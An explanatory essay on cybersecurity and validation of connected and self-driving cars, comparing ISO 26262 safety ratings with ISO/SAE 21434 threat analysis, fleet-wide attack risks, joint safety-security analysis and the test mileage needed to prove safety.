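# Cybersecurity of connected and self-driving vehicles and the case for validating them before public use

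## What a connected or self-driving car relies on, and what prior validation would mean

A connected car is a motor vehicle that exchanges data with computers elsewhere, usually over a mobile phone network. A self-driving car has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving within stated conditions, without a human driver. Many connected cars still need a driver, but robotaxis, the driverless taxis run by companies such as Waymo, are both connected and self-driving. Carmakers have long worked to keep a car's electronics from failing dangerously. Two newer questions are how far the same care should extend to the car's software, chips, resistance to attack and handling of personal data, and whether a government should allow such a car on public roads before someone has shown that it is sound in all these respects.

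### From a phone to a door lock

Small computers called electronic control units (ECUs) run functions such as braking, steering and door locks. A typical connected car has hundreds of them, according to *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026).

When an owner taps "unlock" in the manufacturer's phone app, the app sends a request over the internet to the manufacturer's servers, called the back end. The back end checks that the account is allowed to control the car, then sends the command over the mobile network to the car's cellular unit. That unit also checks the command, then puts a message on the car's internal network, typically a CAN bus, which is shared wiring that many ECUs read from and write to. The door ECU reads the message and unlocks the door.

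An outsider could intervene at each of these steps. Wang and colleagues collected 649 exploitable flaws in 48 vehicles, most of them from eight hacking contests in China in 2023 and 2024, and confirmed each on a real car. Some phone apps tied a command only to the vehicle identification number, without further encryption. The back end and related cloud services had 245 of the flaws, more than any other location. At the cellular unit, leaked or badly managed digital certificates weaken the check on who sent a command. The internal network usually accepts any device attached to it, so a message from a foreign device passes as genuine. A contactless key provides another radio route to the same lock, without a phone or server. Contest results show where skilled people looked and found flaws, but they don't measure how dangerous each location is.

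The steps also differ in how many cars an attack can affect. Someone who tampers with the wiring affects one car, whereas someone who controls the back end may be able to command every car it serves. In RAND's *Ensuring Cybersecurity Is Vital for a Driverless Future* (2018), Erik Silfversten and Nathan Ryan recalled that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had named "a fleet-wide hack" as his biggest concern. An attacker doesn't have to break in, because employees can abuse their access to the servers. This is the first threat listed in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rules on vehicle cybersecurity.

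### From a sensor to the brakes

A self-driving car can carry out every step of a braking decision on board. Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025) describe the usual sequence in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect a shape ahead, while a satellite receiver and motion sensors determine the car's position. Perception software turns the readings into a description of the scene, such as a pedestrian walking near the kerb. Prediction software estimates where the pedestrian will be in the next few seconds. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, control software turns that choice into a brake command, and an actuator applies the brakes.

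An attacker may be able to mislead the car without entering any of its computers. *Why AV safety and cybersecurity need to be pursued in tandem*, by Marjory Blumenthal of the research organisation RAND, gives the example of altering a stop sign so that the perception software misreads it. An attacker could also imitate satellite signals, interfere with a sensor or replace it with a doctored one. The UNECE regulation requires vehicles to guard against false messages by checking their origin, but light reflected from a street sign carries no signature to check. For sensors, the regulation suggests comparing data from several sources, which helps unless the attacker has fooled them all.

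Further along the chain, a false message on the internal network could contradict the planner's command. An intruder could also tamper with the software long before the journey. Haque and colleagues trace the supply chain of driving software from open-source libraries and purchased modules, through the systems that assemble the code, to the over-the-air updates that change it after sale. A library altered at the start of that supply chain can end up in the program that controls braking.

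### Levels of automation and the missing driver

The car industry commonly describes automation on a scale from 0 to 5, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature steers or controls speed and a Level 2 feature does both, but the driver still watches the road and handles whatever the feature misses. From Level 3 upwards the system counts as an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system can do all the driving in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. When it cannot continue, it prompts the person in the seat to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 system must drive without a person to take over, within limits such as a mapped city centre, and be able to bring the car to a stable stop. Level 5 removes those limits.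 Božović (2026) places Waymo's cars at Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

A human driver is a useful backstop because they can often respond to a problem without knowing its cause. Someone who feels the car drift towards a barrier can grab the wheel whether a sensor has failed, the software has misread the lane or an attacker has sent a false message. People are unreliable in this role, and according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Computers on Wheels* (2022), even low levels of automation induce complacency. Even so, a Level 4 automated driving system (ADS) has to handle these problems without a human to fall back on.

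According to SAE International, the fallback, a manoeuvre that ends in a safe stop, is needed when a failure keeps the system from driving reliably or when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for. The car's diagnostics can usually detect a dead radar or a lost power supply, but they may miss a forged position signal because the readings look normal, and the system would then not start the fallback. Robotaxi operators restore some human judgement by having remote staff assist cars in difficulty, but this adds another link that an intruder could misuse.

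### What can go wrong, and what engineers call it

*Driverless Motor Vehicles Not Yet Ready for Prime Time*, a National Academies article that draws on experience with aircraft automation, treats two questions as fundamental: what happens if the automation fails, and what happens if it meets circumstances its designers did not anticipate? A separate branch of car engineering deals with each question.

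The first belongs to functional safety, which means freedom from unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. Its main standard is ISO 26262, which grades hazards from A to D, with D the most critical. A typical failure is a radar that stops detecting objects in the car's path.

The second question concerns the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk when nothing has broken but the design handles a situation badly. In March 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise hit the back of a San Francisco city bus. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Autonomous Vehicles*, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, attributed the crash to a wrong prediction by the software, which would mean every part was working.

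Cybersecurity protects the vehicle and its online services against deliberate interference, which neither question covers. In September 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw in Kia's authorisation checks that would have let an attacker control a car remotely using only its licence plate number. Wang and colleagues cite this flaw as an example of the security risks of connected cars, alongside the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to identify. The pairing blurs the distinction between attacks and failures of perception, which need different remedies. The Uber crash involved no attacker, so stricter authorisation would not have prevented it. Some cases involve both. An altered stop sign is an attack, but it works only because the perception software handles unusual signs badly.

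Software and hardware assurance is about evidence. It means justified confidence that code and chips do what they should and contain no exploitable flaws.

- On the software side, Haque and colleagues report that memory errors remain common in programs written in C and C++, the languages that handle the performance-critical work in the leading open-source driving systems. An example is a program that writes past the space reserved for its data. In planning software such an error could produce a wrong command, or give an intruder a way to take over the program.
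- On the hardware side, a factory may leave a debugging port active on a chip after development, which gives anyone who reaches it more access than a driver or mechanic should have.

Evidence that a processor handles one kind of problem does not automatically show that it handles another. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes an Andes Technology processor that was certified in 2025 at the highest ISO 26262 grade. Part of its protection is a pair of cores that run in lockstep, so a mismatch between their outputs reveals a fault. If both cores shared a design flaw, they would produce the same wrong output, and comparing them would not reveal it.

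Data protection concerns who may collect, use and pass on information about identifiable people. It fails, for example, if a rental car still holds the last customer's address book and journeys when the next customer drives off. European law requires companies that handle personal data to secure them in proportion to the risk, so data protection overlaps with cybersecurity. But it also restricts what the company itself may do with the data. A manufacturer could keep every intruder out of its servers and still break the rules by selling drivers' location histories without their consent.

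### Verification, validation and approval

Verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validation shows that the finished system is fit for its real use. If a specification requires a car to brake for any pedestrian who crosses at walking pace in daylight, a series of runs on a test track could verify that it does. The car could still fail validation, because people on real streets also run, push bicycles and cross at night, and the specification omitted those cases. Likewise, a security test can confirm that the car rejects every unsigned command without showing whether anyone considered the risk from the employee who holds the signing key.

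Certification is a formal statement that something meets a set of requirements, and its value depends on those requirements and the checks behind them. It can apply to a component, as it did with the Andes processor, or to a manufacturer's procedures for managing cybersecurity. UNECE requires a certificate for those procedures, valid for at most three years, before an authority approves any of the manufacturer's models.

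Type approval is a government authority's approval of a vehicle model before it may be sold. An independent institution tests the vehicle and writes a report, which a public authority uses to make its decision, according to *Harmonization of conditions for approval* by the VDA, the German carmakers' association. Under a 1958 UN agreement, an approval from one member country's authority also holds in other member countries that apply the same regulation, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *UNECE Type Approval* explains for Britain.

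The United States relies on self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the rules. The federal regulator, NHTSA, does not approve vehicles, though it has run compliance tests since 1968. Under type approval, an authority could enforce a demand for validation before certification by withholding approval. In the United States, validation would have to become a condition of the manufacturer's declaration or of a new permit. Some states already require permits for driverless services, and California suspended Cruise's in 2023.

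### The claim, in two propositions

The claim under examination joins two propositions that can stand or fall separately. The first is that software and hardware assurance, cybersecurity and data protection deserve the same weight as functional safety. "Same weight" need not mean the same budget. A workable reading is that a serious shortcoming in any of the four is enough to hold a vehicle back, however well it does in the other three. (SOTIF counts here as part of safety, alongside functional safety.)

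In a RAND commentary, Silfversten and Ryan suggest that, compared with the crashes then in the news, people should be "equally, if not more, concerned" about cybersecurity. AutoVision News' *Cybersecurity is a Safety Issue* asks carmakers to treat cybersecurity as they treat functional safety. Blumenthal asks, more modestly, that the teams responsible for the two stop working separately. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and standards, treats security as a prerequisite of safety. Haque and colleagues advocate software assurance, finding that secure programming is often an afterthought and arguing that it should come much earlier in development.

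Nearly all of this support is based on the danger that an attack could cause a crash. That argument does little to support data protection, since a leaked journey history does not cause one. VDA's *Cyber security* treats customers' privacy and vehicle safety as parts of automotive security but does not rank them. The case for giving personal data equal weight needs other grounds and is the least developed part of the proposition.

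The second proposition is that no vehicle should be certified for public use until robust validation has shown it to be sound in all four respects. Semiconductor Engineering argues for much of this and includes cybersecurity among the issues to settle before Level 4 and 5 cars drive unattended. MITRE's *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) calls for a comprehensive safety framework, partly because it may not be feasible to introduce the vehicles gradually with people ready to intervene. The Eno Center for Transportation's *How to Certify the Safety of Automated Vehicles* favours certification by measured performance, such as proof that a car is ten times safer than human drivers in the conditions its certificate covers. A writer in Scientific American wants Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, limited to places where it has proved safe.

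Governments have taken some steps toward requiring such validation. UN rules for automated driving, adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to show sound design and validation through simulation, track tests and road trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules build on the safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning but declined to call them a "definitive validation" of the technology.

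Critics can argue against giving data leaks the same weight as crashes, because crashes can kill people and leaks seldom do. They can add that privacy law already governs personal data, and that UNECE's cybersecurity rules expressly leave that law unchanged.

Prior validation draws more objections:

- Zero risk is unattainable, as the Carnegie Endowment article concedes, so "sound" requires a threshold on which people would have to agree.
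- Attackers adapt to whatever they face, which limits how long any test result stays good.
- The distance a car would have to drive to prove itself safe is, in MITRE's words, "unachievably large".
- Delay has a cost of its own if the technology would save lives.
- American carmakers, through the American Automotive Policy Council, defend self-certification as leaving them free to innovate in testing while many of them find the US rules harder to meet.
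- An over-the-air update can change a car the week after its approval, and the software on the road is then no longer the software that anyone examined.

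## Why analysis of accidental failure does not cover deliberate attack

The argument for giving cybersecurity the same weight as functional safety is that an attacker chooses the car, the moment and the weak point, whereas faults occur at some average rate regardless of their consequences. Car engineers have an established method for faults, ISO 26262, and a newer one for attacks, ISO/SAE 21434. The two methods can give very different results for the same event.

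### How engineers rate a malfunction

ISO 26262 counts only physical injury and damage to health as harm, as Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains. Analysts list the ways a function could malfunction and the driving situations in which each malfunction would be dangerous. They then rate every combination on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
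- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often a car is in that driving situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that an average driver could hardly avoid the harm.

Analysts add the three numbers. Sums of 7, 8, 9 and 10 give automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) A, B, C and D. If the sum is lower, or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough. The target for ASIL D hardware is that random failures defeat the safety goal at most 10 times per billion hours.

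Nobody has to estimate how likely the malfunction is before setting the level. The level determines how unlikely engineers have to make it.

Removing the driver raises the ASIL. A malfunction rated S3, E4 and C1 scores 8, or ASIL B, because most drivers could control it. With nobody at the wheel, the controllability rating becomes C3, which raises the score to 10 and the level to ASIL D. Schildbach expects high ASILs to be the rule from automation Level 3 upwards, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) predicts the same for some systems.

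### How engineers rate an attack

ISO (2021) developed ISO/SAE 21434 with SAE International. The standard's central procedure is a threat analysis and risk assessment, which Breier and Hou (2026) describe in detail in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. Analysts start with something worth protecting, such as the integrity of brake commands, and describe the damage if an attacker compromised it. They rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts separately as negligible, moderate, major or severe. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), they must derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, so the two standards share a scale for injuries.

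The analysts then trace the paths an attacker could take and rate the feasibility of each from very low to high. Where several paths lead to the same damage, the easiest one normally counts. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. Piątek (2024), in *The safety analysis of the in-vehicle control systems*, reproduces the standard's example matrix:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate | Major | Severe |
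|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The company finally decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

ISO/SAE 21434 gives examples of how to rate the feasibility of an attack but does not prescribe a method. The simplest example rates attacks only by how close the attacker must get, from high for an attack over a network to very low for one that needs physical access. A more detailed method adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low.

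### One braking event, two methods

Suppose a car brakes hard on a busy motorway because its brake controller received a false command from the infotainment unit, the computer that runs the screen, music and phone connection. The ratings below are illustrative.

Under ISO 26262, hard braking for no reason on a motorway rates S3 because it could cause a fatal rear-end collision, E4 because motorway driving is common, and C3 because the people involved could do little about it. The ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. Piątek gives "unjustified strong deceleration" the same ratings in a study of a motorway driving system.

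That level passes down to the parts that carry out or request braking. The infotainment unit does neither, so it can stay at ordinary quality management if engineers show that it cannot interfere with the brakes. This is reasonable to show for accidental faults. A broken unit may stop sending messages or send corrupted ones, which the receiver can detect with a checksum (a number calculated from the message). A random fault is very unlikely to produce a well-formed brake command.

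An intruder would write that command deliberately and give it a correct checksum. ISO/SAE 21434 would rate the safety impact as severe. The simple method gives high feasibility and a risk value of 5 if the intruder can reach the infotainment unit over the mobile network and pass from there to the internal network, as weak isolation allowed in the Jeep Cherokee demonstration. It gives very low feasibility and a risk value of 2 if the attack has to start with a device plugged into the dashboard, regardless of how well the systems behind the socket are protected.

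An attack's score under the points method depends on what attackers already know. The first person to develop an attack might need up to six months (17 points), expert skills (6) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 27 points, which means very low feasibility and a risk value of 2. Once someone has published the attack, a proficient attacker (3) might need only a week (1) and ordinary equipment (0) to copy it. The total falls to 4 points, which means high feasibility and a risk value of 5.

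| Analysis | Ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, braking | S3 + E4 + C3 = 10 | ASIL D |
| ISO 26262, infotainment unit | No part in braking | Quality management |
| ISO/SAE 21434, by distance, mobile network | Severe, high | Risk 5 |
| ISO/SAE 21434, by distance, plugged-in device | Severe, very low | Risk 2 |
| ISO/SAE 21434, by points, pioneer | Severe, very low (27) | Risk 2 |
| ISO/SAE 21434, by points, imitator | Severe, high (4) | Risk 5 |

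ISO 26262 puts the strictest demands on the brakes, while the analysis under the security standard directs attention to the infotainment unit and the boundary behind it. The ASIL also stays the same unless the function or its use changes, whereas the security risk value rose from 2 to 5 without any change to the car.

Exposure is another source of disagreement. Piątek rates a collision with a solid object as potentially fatal and uncontrollable but very unlikely to arise (E1), which gives a sum of 7 and only ASIL A. Rarity is a good reason for a lower level only when the cause is chance, because an attacker can wait for the rare situation or bring it about. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) gives the similar example of a failure of the car's internal network, which is very rare by accident but easy for an intruder with access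 to cause.

Schildbach notes that security lies outside the scope of ISO 26262 and regards it as a largely separate problem that engineers can tackle independently. An ASIL D certificate is therefore not evidence that a chip can resist attacks. Breier and Hou cite experiments in which lockstep chips with that certification proved vulnerable to deliberately induced faults.

The security ratings have their own weakness because they depend heavily on assumptions. Breier and Hou applied the points method to one hardware attack and obtained all four feasibility ratings, depending on whether the attacker was a pioneer or an imitator and how much access the attacker had. With a major impact, the risk value ranged from 1 to 4. A low value may therefore reflect an analyst's optimistic assumptions more than the car's protection.

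### Why redundancy works against chance

Engineers often protect a critical function by duplicating it. The chance that both channels fail equals the chance that one fails, multiplied by the chance that the other fails given that the first has. With illustrative figures for a single trip:

- If the channels are independent and each fails with probability 1 in 10,000, both fail with probability 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.
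- If every failure comes from a flaw that both channels share, the second is certain to fail with the first. The probability of losing both is 1 in 10,000, as if there were only one channel.
- If an attacker knows the shared flaw and can trigger it at will, the probability is close to 1 on any trip the attacker chooses.

Even a few shared failures remove much of the benefit of having two channels. If only one failure in a hundred affects both channels, the probability of losing both is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher than for independent channels.

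Schildbach cites findings that independent teams writing the same program tend to make the same errors, and concludes that duplication cannot reliably protect software as it protects hardware. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise engineers not to assume independence and to base estimates of joint failure on experiments where they can. ISO 26262 lets engineers lower the ASIL of redundant parts only if the parts are sufficiently independent. A security flaw shared by those parts would undermine that independence without appearing in the hardware failure rates.

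Using different designs for the two channels helps, because an attacker then has to find two flaws, but it adds far less protection against attack than against accidental failure. If each flaw takes three months to find, finding both takes about six. If accidental failures are independent, the chance of both channels failing is the product of their separate probabilities, which is much smaller than either. A second design also brings more code and more connections to attack, and Bloomfield and colleagues recommend weighing this against the benefits of diversity.

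### A million cars with the same software

A software flaw shared by both channels in one car is also present in every other car that runs the same software. Suppose, again for illustration, that a fleet has a million cars with the independent channels described above, and each car makes two trips a day. The fleet makes 2 million trips a day, so a double failure happens about once every 50 days, or seven times a year. Each failure affects one car, and the cars are in different places.

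If the two channels share a flaw that an attacker can reach through the mobile network, an attack that succeeds against a tenth of the fleet would affect 100,000 cars at once. If the chance of such an attack were 1 per cent a year, it would affect a long-run average of 1,000 cars a year, compared with seven from accidental double failures. The averages would match only if the attack happened about once every 14,000 years.

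The weak point in this comparison is the 1 per cent figure. Engineers can measure how often a component wears out, but they have no comparable record for an attack that has never happened. The calculation shows how much depends on this figure but does not establish its value. It also leaves out timing, which matters because emergency services can attend seven incidents spread over a year far more easily than thousands in one evening.

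In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) modelled what would happen if an attack stopped many cars where they were. In their model, a road is blocked when stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are less than 14 metres apart, too close for another car to pass between them. One kilometre of a two-lane road with six stopped cars in each lane has 36 pairs of cars in neighbouring lanes, and each pair has about a 2.8 per cent chance of blocking the road. The chance that no pair blocks it is 0.972 to the power of 36, or about 36 per cent. The chance that the road is blocked is therefore about 64 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that the researchers report. Six cars per kilometre per lane is less than 5 per cent of the density of bumper-to-bumper traffic.

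They then applied the model to the streets of Manhattan. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, the street network broke into separate pieces and access to emergency services fell sharply. With 2,500 stopped cars across the island, more than 95 per cent of street segments stayed connected, yet one simulated attack of that size blocked over 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. The model places the stopped cars at random and assumes the attack has succeeded, so it provides evidence about the consequences of an attack but not its likelihood.

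Attacks that need physical access can also threaten a whole fleet. If every car of a model holds the same secret key, an attacker can buy a spare part, extract the key in a laboratory and use it against other cars. Breier and Hou point out that the simple distance method gives a fleet-wide key behind an open debugging port the same rating as a key inside a tested secure chip. Giving each car its own key limits the damage to one car. Vivek and colleagues similarly propose splitting communications into compartments so that no single intrusion reaches every vehicle.

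### Analysing safety and security together

If faults and attacks can produce the same event, analysing them together makes sense. Engineers have used fault trees since the 1960s to trace how small failures combine into a large one. The top of the tree is an event such as "the car brakes for no reason". Beneath it, an OR gate means any one of several causes is enough, while an AND gate means all of them are necessary. Attack trees, which followed in the 1990s, apply the same structure to the steps of an attack.

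A joint tree for the braking example could have an OR gate with two branches. One would contain faults in the sensors and the brake controller. The other would contain the false command, with an AND gate beneath it because the intruder must both enter the infotainment unit and cross its boundary with the internal network. Engineers could then see that a stronger boundary blocks this attack but does not protect against a faulty sensor.

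Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* that putting numbers into a tree that combines faults and attacks is harder. If two independent faults each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, a fault tree gives a 19 per cent chance that at least one does. An attack tree with two routes that each offer a 10 per cent chance of success gives 10 per cent, because it assumes that the attacker takes the best route. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a joint tree needs a rule for combining them.

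Kolb and colleagues compared 14 methods for modelling safety and security together. They looked for four possible relationships between the two: one may depend on the other, or they may reinforce each other, conflict, or be independent. Most methods extended existing fault trees and attack trees. None introduced a new way to represent the interactions or a new measure of the trade-offs, and Kolb and colleagues concluded that the interaction was "still ill-understood".

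Piątek offers a process instead of a new kind of tree. Safety and security teams start from a shared description of the system and exchange findings at set points. Applied to a motorway driving system, the process covered 26 potential hazards and 943 threat scenarios. All 14 damage scenarios affected safety, eight of them severely. Piątek reports a reduction in effort of up to 66.5 per cent, but this figure is the share of work items common to both disciplines, such as 76 of 119 requirements, not hours saved. The overlap is still good evidence that separate teams would duplicate much of each other's work.

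*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) argues for keeping safety and security separate but coordinated rather than fully integrated, partly because understanding an attacker's motives takes more than existing safety techniques. Either way, one analysis before launch is not enough. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend repeating the hazard analysis periodically, and whenever a safety-related component changes or new information about threats appears.

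### When a safety measure helps the attacker

Joint analysis matters most where safety and security conflict. Kolb and colleagues give the example of a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. A building can release its locks when the fire alarm sounds, but then a burglar can get in by setting off the alarm.

Schildbach criticises ISO 26262 for tacitly assuming that a vehicle is safe once a faulty function has switched off. That holds for many driver aids, because the driver carries on without them, but a driverless car has to keep working at least until it has stopped somewhere suitable. An attacker who can trigger the fault detector can exploit this emergency stop to halt the car without gaining control of the brakes.

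Vivek and colleagues describe a case in which a defence against attack causes harm. Software that detects an intrusion puts the car into a "safe mode" and stops it, which lowers the risk of a crash but leaves an obstacle on the road. If the software responds this way across a fleet, it could produce the gridlock in their model.

Removing the stop would be worse, because a car with a real fault would keep driving. Engineers can make the trigger harder to forge, for example by requiring proof of who sent a remote stop command. But a check strict enough to reject every forged command may also reject a genuine one when a key has expired or a connection is poor. Some of these choices go beyond engineering. Piątek leaves open whether a car should keep running once its manufacturer recognises a serious threat, and whether the manufacturer may lawfully switch it off.

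### What "equal weight" could mean

Devoting equal effort to accidental failures and deliberate attacks is hard to defend. The motorway system had 26 hazards and 943 threat scenarios, so equal effort per item would lead to a very different budget from equal effort in total. Much of the work also serves both safety and security. Breier and Hou consider it economically unrealistic to test every ECU against every physical attack, and it would make little sense to spend as much on protecting a seat heater as on testing the brakes.

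Treating functional safety and cybersecurity equally can also mean letting either one block approval, which requires a pass mark for each. Functional safety has some pass marks, such as the hardware failure target for ASIL D, but those for cybersecurity are less settled. A planned supplement to ISO/SAE 21434 would let engineers set a target for how feasible an attack may remain once protections are in place. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected publication in early 2026, but DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026) still listed it as a draft in July.

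A pass mark is also unreliable if the same attack can score anywhere from 1 to 4, because a manufacturer could pass by choosing favourable assumptions. For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou suggest that analysts give no credit for a component's resistance until the required evidence exists. Where an attack with major or severe impact could spread to other cars or defeat a central protection such as the check on updates, that evidence must be test results from hardware representative of production, not a description of the design. This puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which an equal power to block approval requires.

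The last possibility is to combine hazards and threats into one score. The Carnegie Endowment reports that industry and governments recognize that judging acceptable risk takes several indicators, and a single number is an appealing way to combine them. Piątek's Weighted Safety Score combines a hazard score and a threat score. The hazard score multiplies severity, exposure and controllability, up to 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. The threat score multiplies impact, likelihood and difficulty of detection, each rated from 1 to 5, up to 125. The final score is the weighted sum of the two, as a percentage of the maximum possible sum.

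The weights vary with the type of system. Safety systems give 0.8 to hazards and 0.2 to threats, connectivity systems reverse those figures, and only sensors give 0.5 to each. In one case, an attacker causes unjustified braking by tampering with the list of objects the car has detected. The hazard score is 36 and the threat score is 5 × 3 × 5 = 75:

(0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 75) / (0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 125) = 43.8 / 53.8 = 81.4 per cent

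Piątek rates this as very high risk. Adding intrusion detection lowers the threat score to 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 and the result to 59.5, or moderate risk. The lower ratings are based on an assumption that the detection works well, not on a test.

The score does not reflect its stated weights, because the threat scale is more than three times as long as the hazard scale. For safety systems, the nominal 80:20 split becomes about 54:46 when both scores are at their maximum. For sensors, the supposedly equal split gives threats 78 per cent of the total. The published results are also inconsistent, since two threats with identical ratings score 83.2 and 77.3 for the same hazard.

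A more basic problem is that adding the scores lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. A safety system with a hazard score of zero and the worst possible threat score totals about 46, which still counts as moderate risk. Correcting the scales would not change this. A combined score may help engineers decide what to fix first, but it cannot ensure that every area is good enough, and it does not include a separate score for data protection. Giving each area equal power to block approval does better on both counts, provided that regulators can agree on the pass marks.

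### Harm without a crash

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that cybersecurity deserves its own weight. If a false brake command matters because it may injure someone, it is one more cause of a hazard that safety engineers already rate. They could add it to their fault tree and treat it according to the injuries it might cause. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge the point when they ask whether it matters if a disruption comes from a failure or an attack.

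The objection is right that not every security flaw is important. A flaw that lets someone change a stranger's radio station should not keep the car off the road. The ISO/SAE 21434 matrix assigns a risk value of only 1 when the impact is negligible, however easy the attack.

But the objection leaves out harms other than injury. Under SAE International's earlier cybersecurity guideline, J3061, as summarised in *Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), every safety-critical system is also critical for cybersecurity, but some systems critical for cybersecurity are not safety-critical. For example, if an attacker steals a year of a car's journey history from the back end, nobody is physically hurt, so the severity under ISO 26262 is S0 and no ASIL applies. Under ISO/SAE 21434, however, analysts could rate the privacy impact as severe. If they also rated the attack's feasibility as high, the risk value would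 be 5, the same as for the false brake command.

An analysis based on injuries in one car can also miss mass disruption. A thousand cars that stop without a collision can keep an ambulance from reaching a hospital, even though each has reached a safe state under the assumption that Schildbach criticises. ISO/SAE 21434 at least has an operational category for recording this disruption, but an analyst who considers one car at a time may still underrate it.

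The reply is stronger for mass disruption, which can cost lives indirectly, than for data protection. A stolen journey history and a fatal crash share a risk value of 5 because both kinds of harm are rated on the same four-word scale, from negligible to severe, so the shared value does not prove that they are equally bad. A threat analysis also covers only attempts to compromise the system, so it could miss a manufacturer's own misuse of the data. Data protection would need a pass mark that covers the manufacturer's conduct as well as an intruder's.

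## What test driving can prove and what delay costs

A safety threshold is useful only if someone can measure whether a car meets it. The obvious way is to drive the cars in traffic and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive. The distance is so long that developers also need other kinds of evidence, and even a completed test would reveal little about how well the cars resist cyberattacks. Waiting for better evidence also does harm, because people keep dying in ordinary cars in the meantime.

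### The arithmetic of test miles

Suppose every mile carries the same small chance, F, of a death. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below F, the test has to be long enough that a car with rate F would pass by luck only one time in 20:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F)

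The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for very small F the natural logarithm of 1 − F is almost exactly −F. The number of failure-free miles is therefore about 3 / F.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

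The required mileage depends on the confidence level and the benchmark. At 50 per cent confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the same formula gives 64 million miles, and at 99 per cent it gives 422 million. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites later rates of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom, which would require about 220 million and 575 million miles. A single death during the test would raise the requirement under the 2013 benchmark to about 435 million miles.

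Most people would want to know more than whether the cars are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure the rate to within 20 per cent, and to show that it is 20 per cent below the human rate:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
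| Rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test needs 8.8 billion miles because it has to record about 96 deaths to reach that precision. The last row assumes a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. By the same formula, smaller improvements would take far more driving to detect, about 51 billion miles for 10 per cent and 215 billion for 5 per cent. A more lenient test would only have to show that the cars are not much worse than people. If the cars were really 20 per cent safer, ruling out that they were more than 20 per cent worse would take about 2.8 billion miles.

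When Kalra and Paddock made these calculations, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, and *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives 271 million in September. That is plenty for comparing common events. Waymo reports that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent comparison that also favours the robotaxis.

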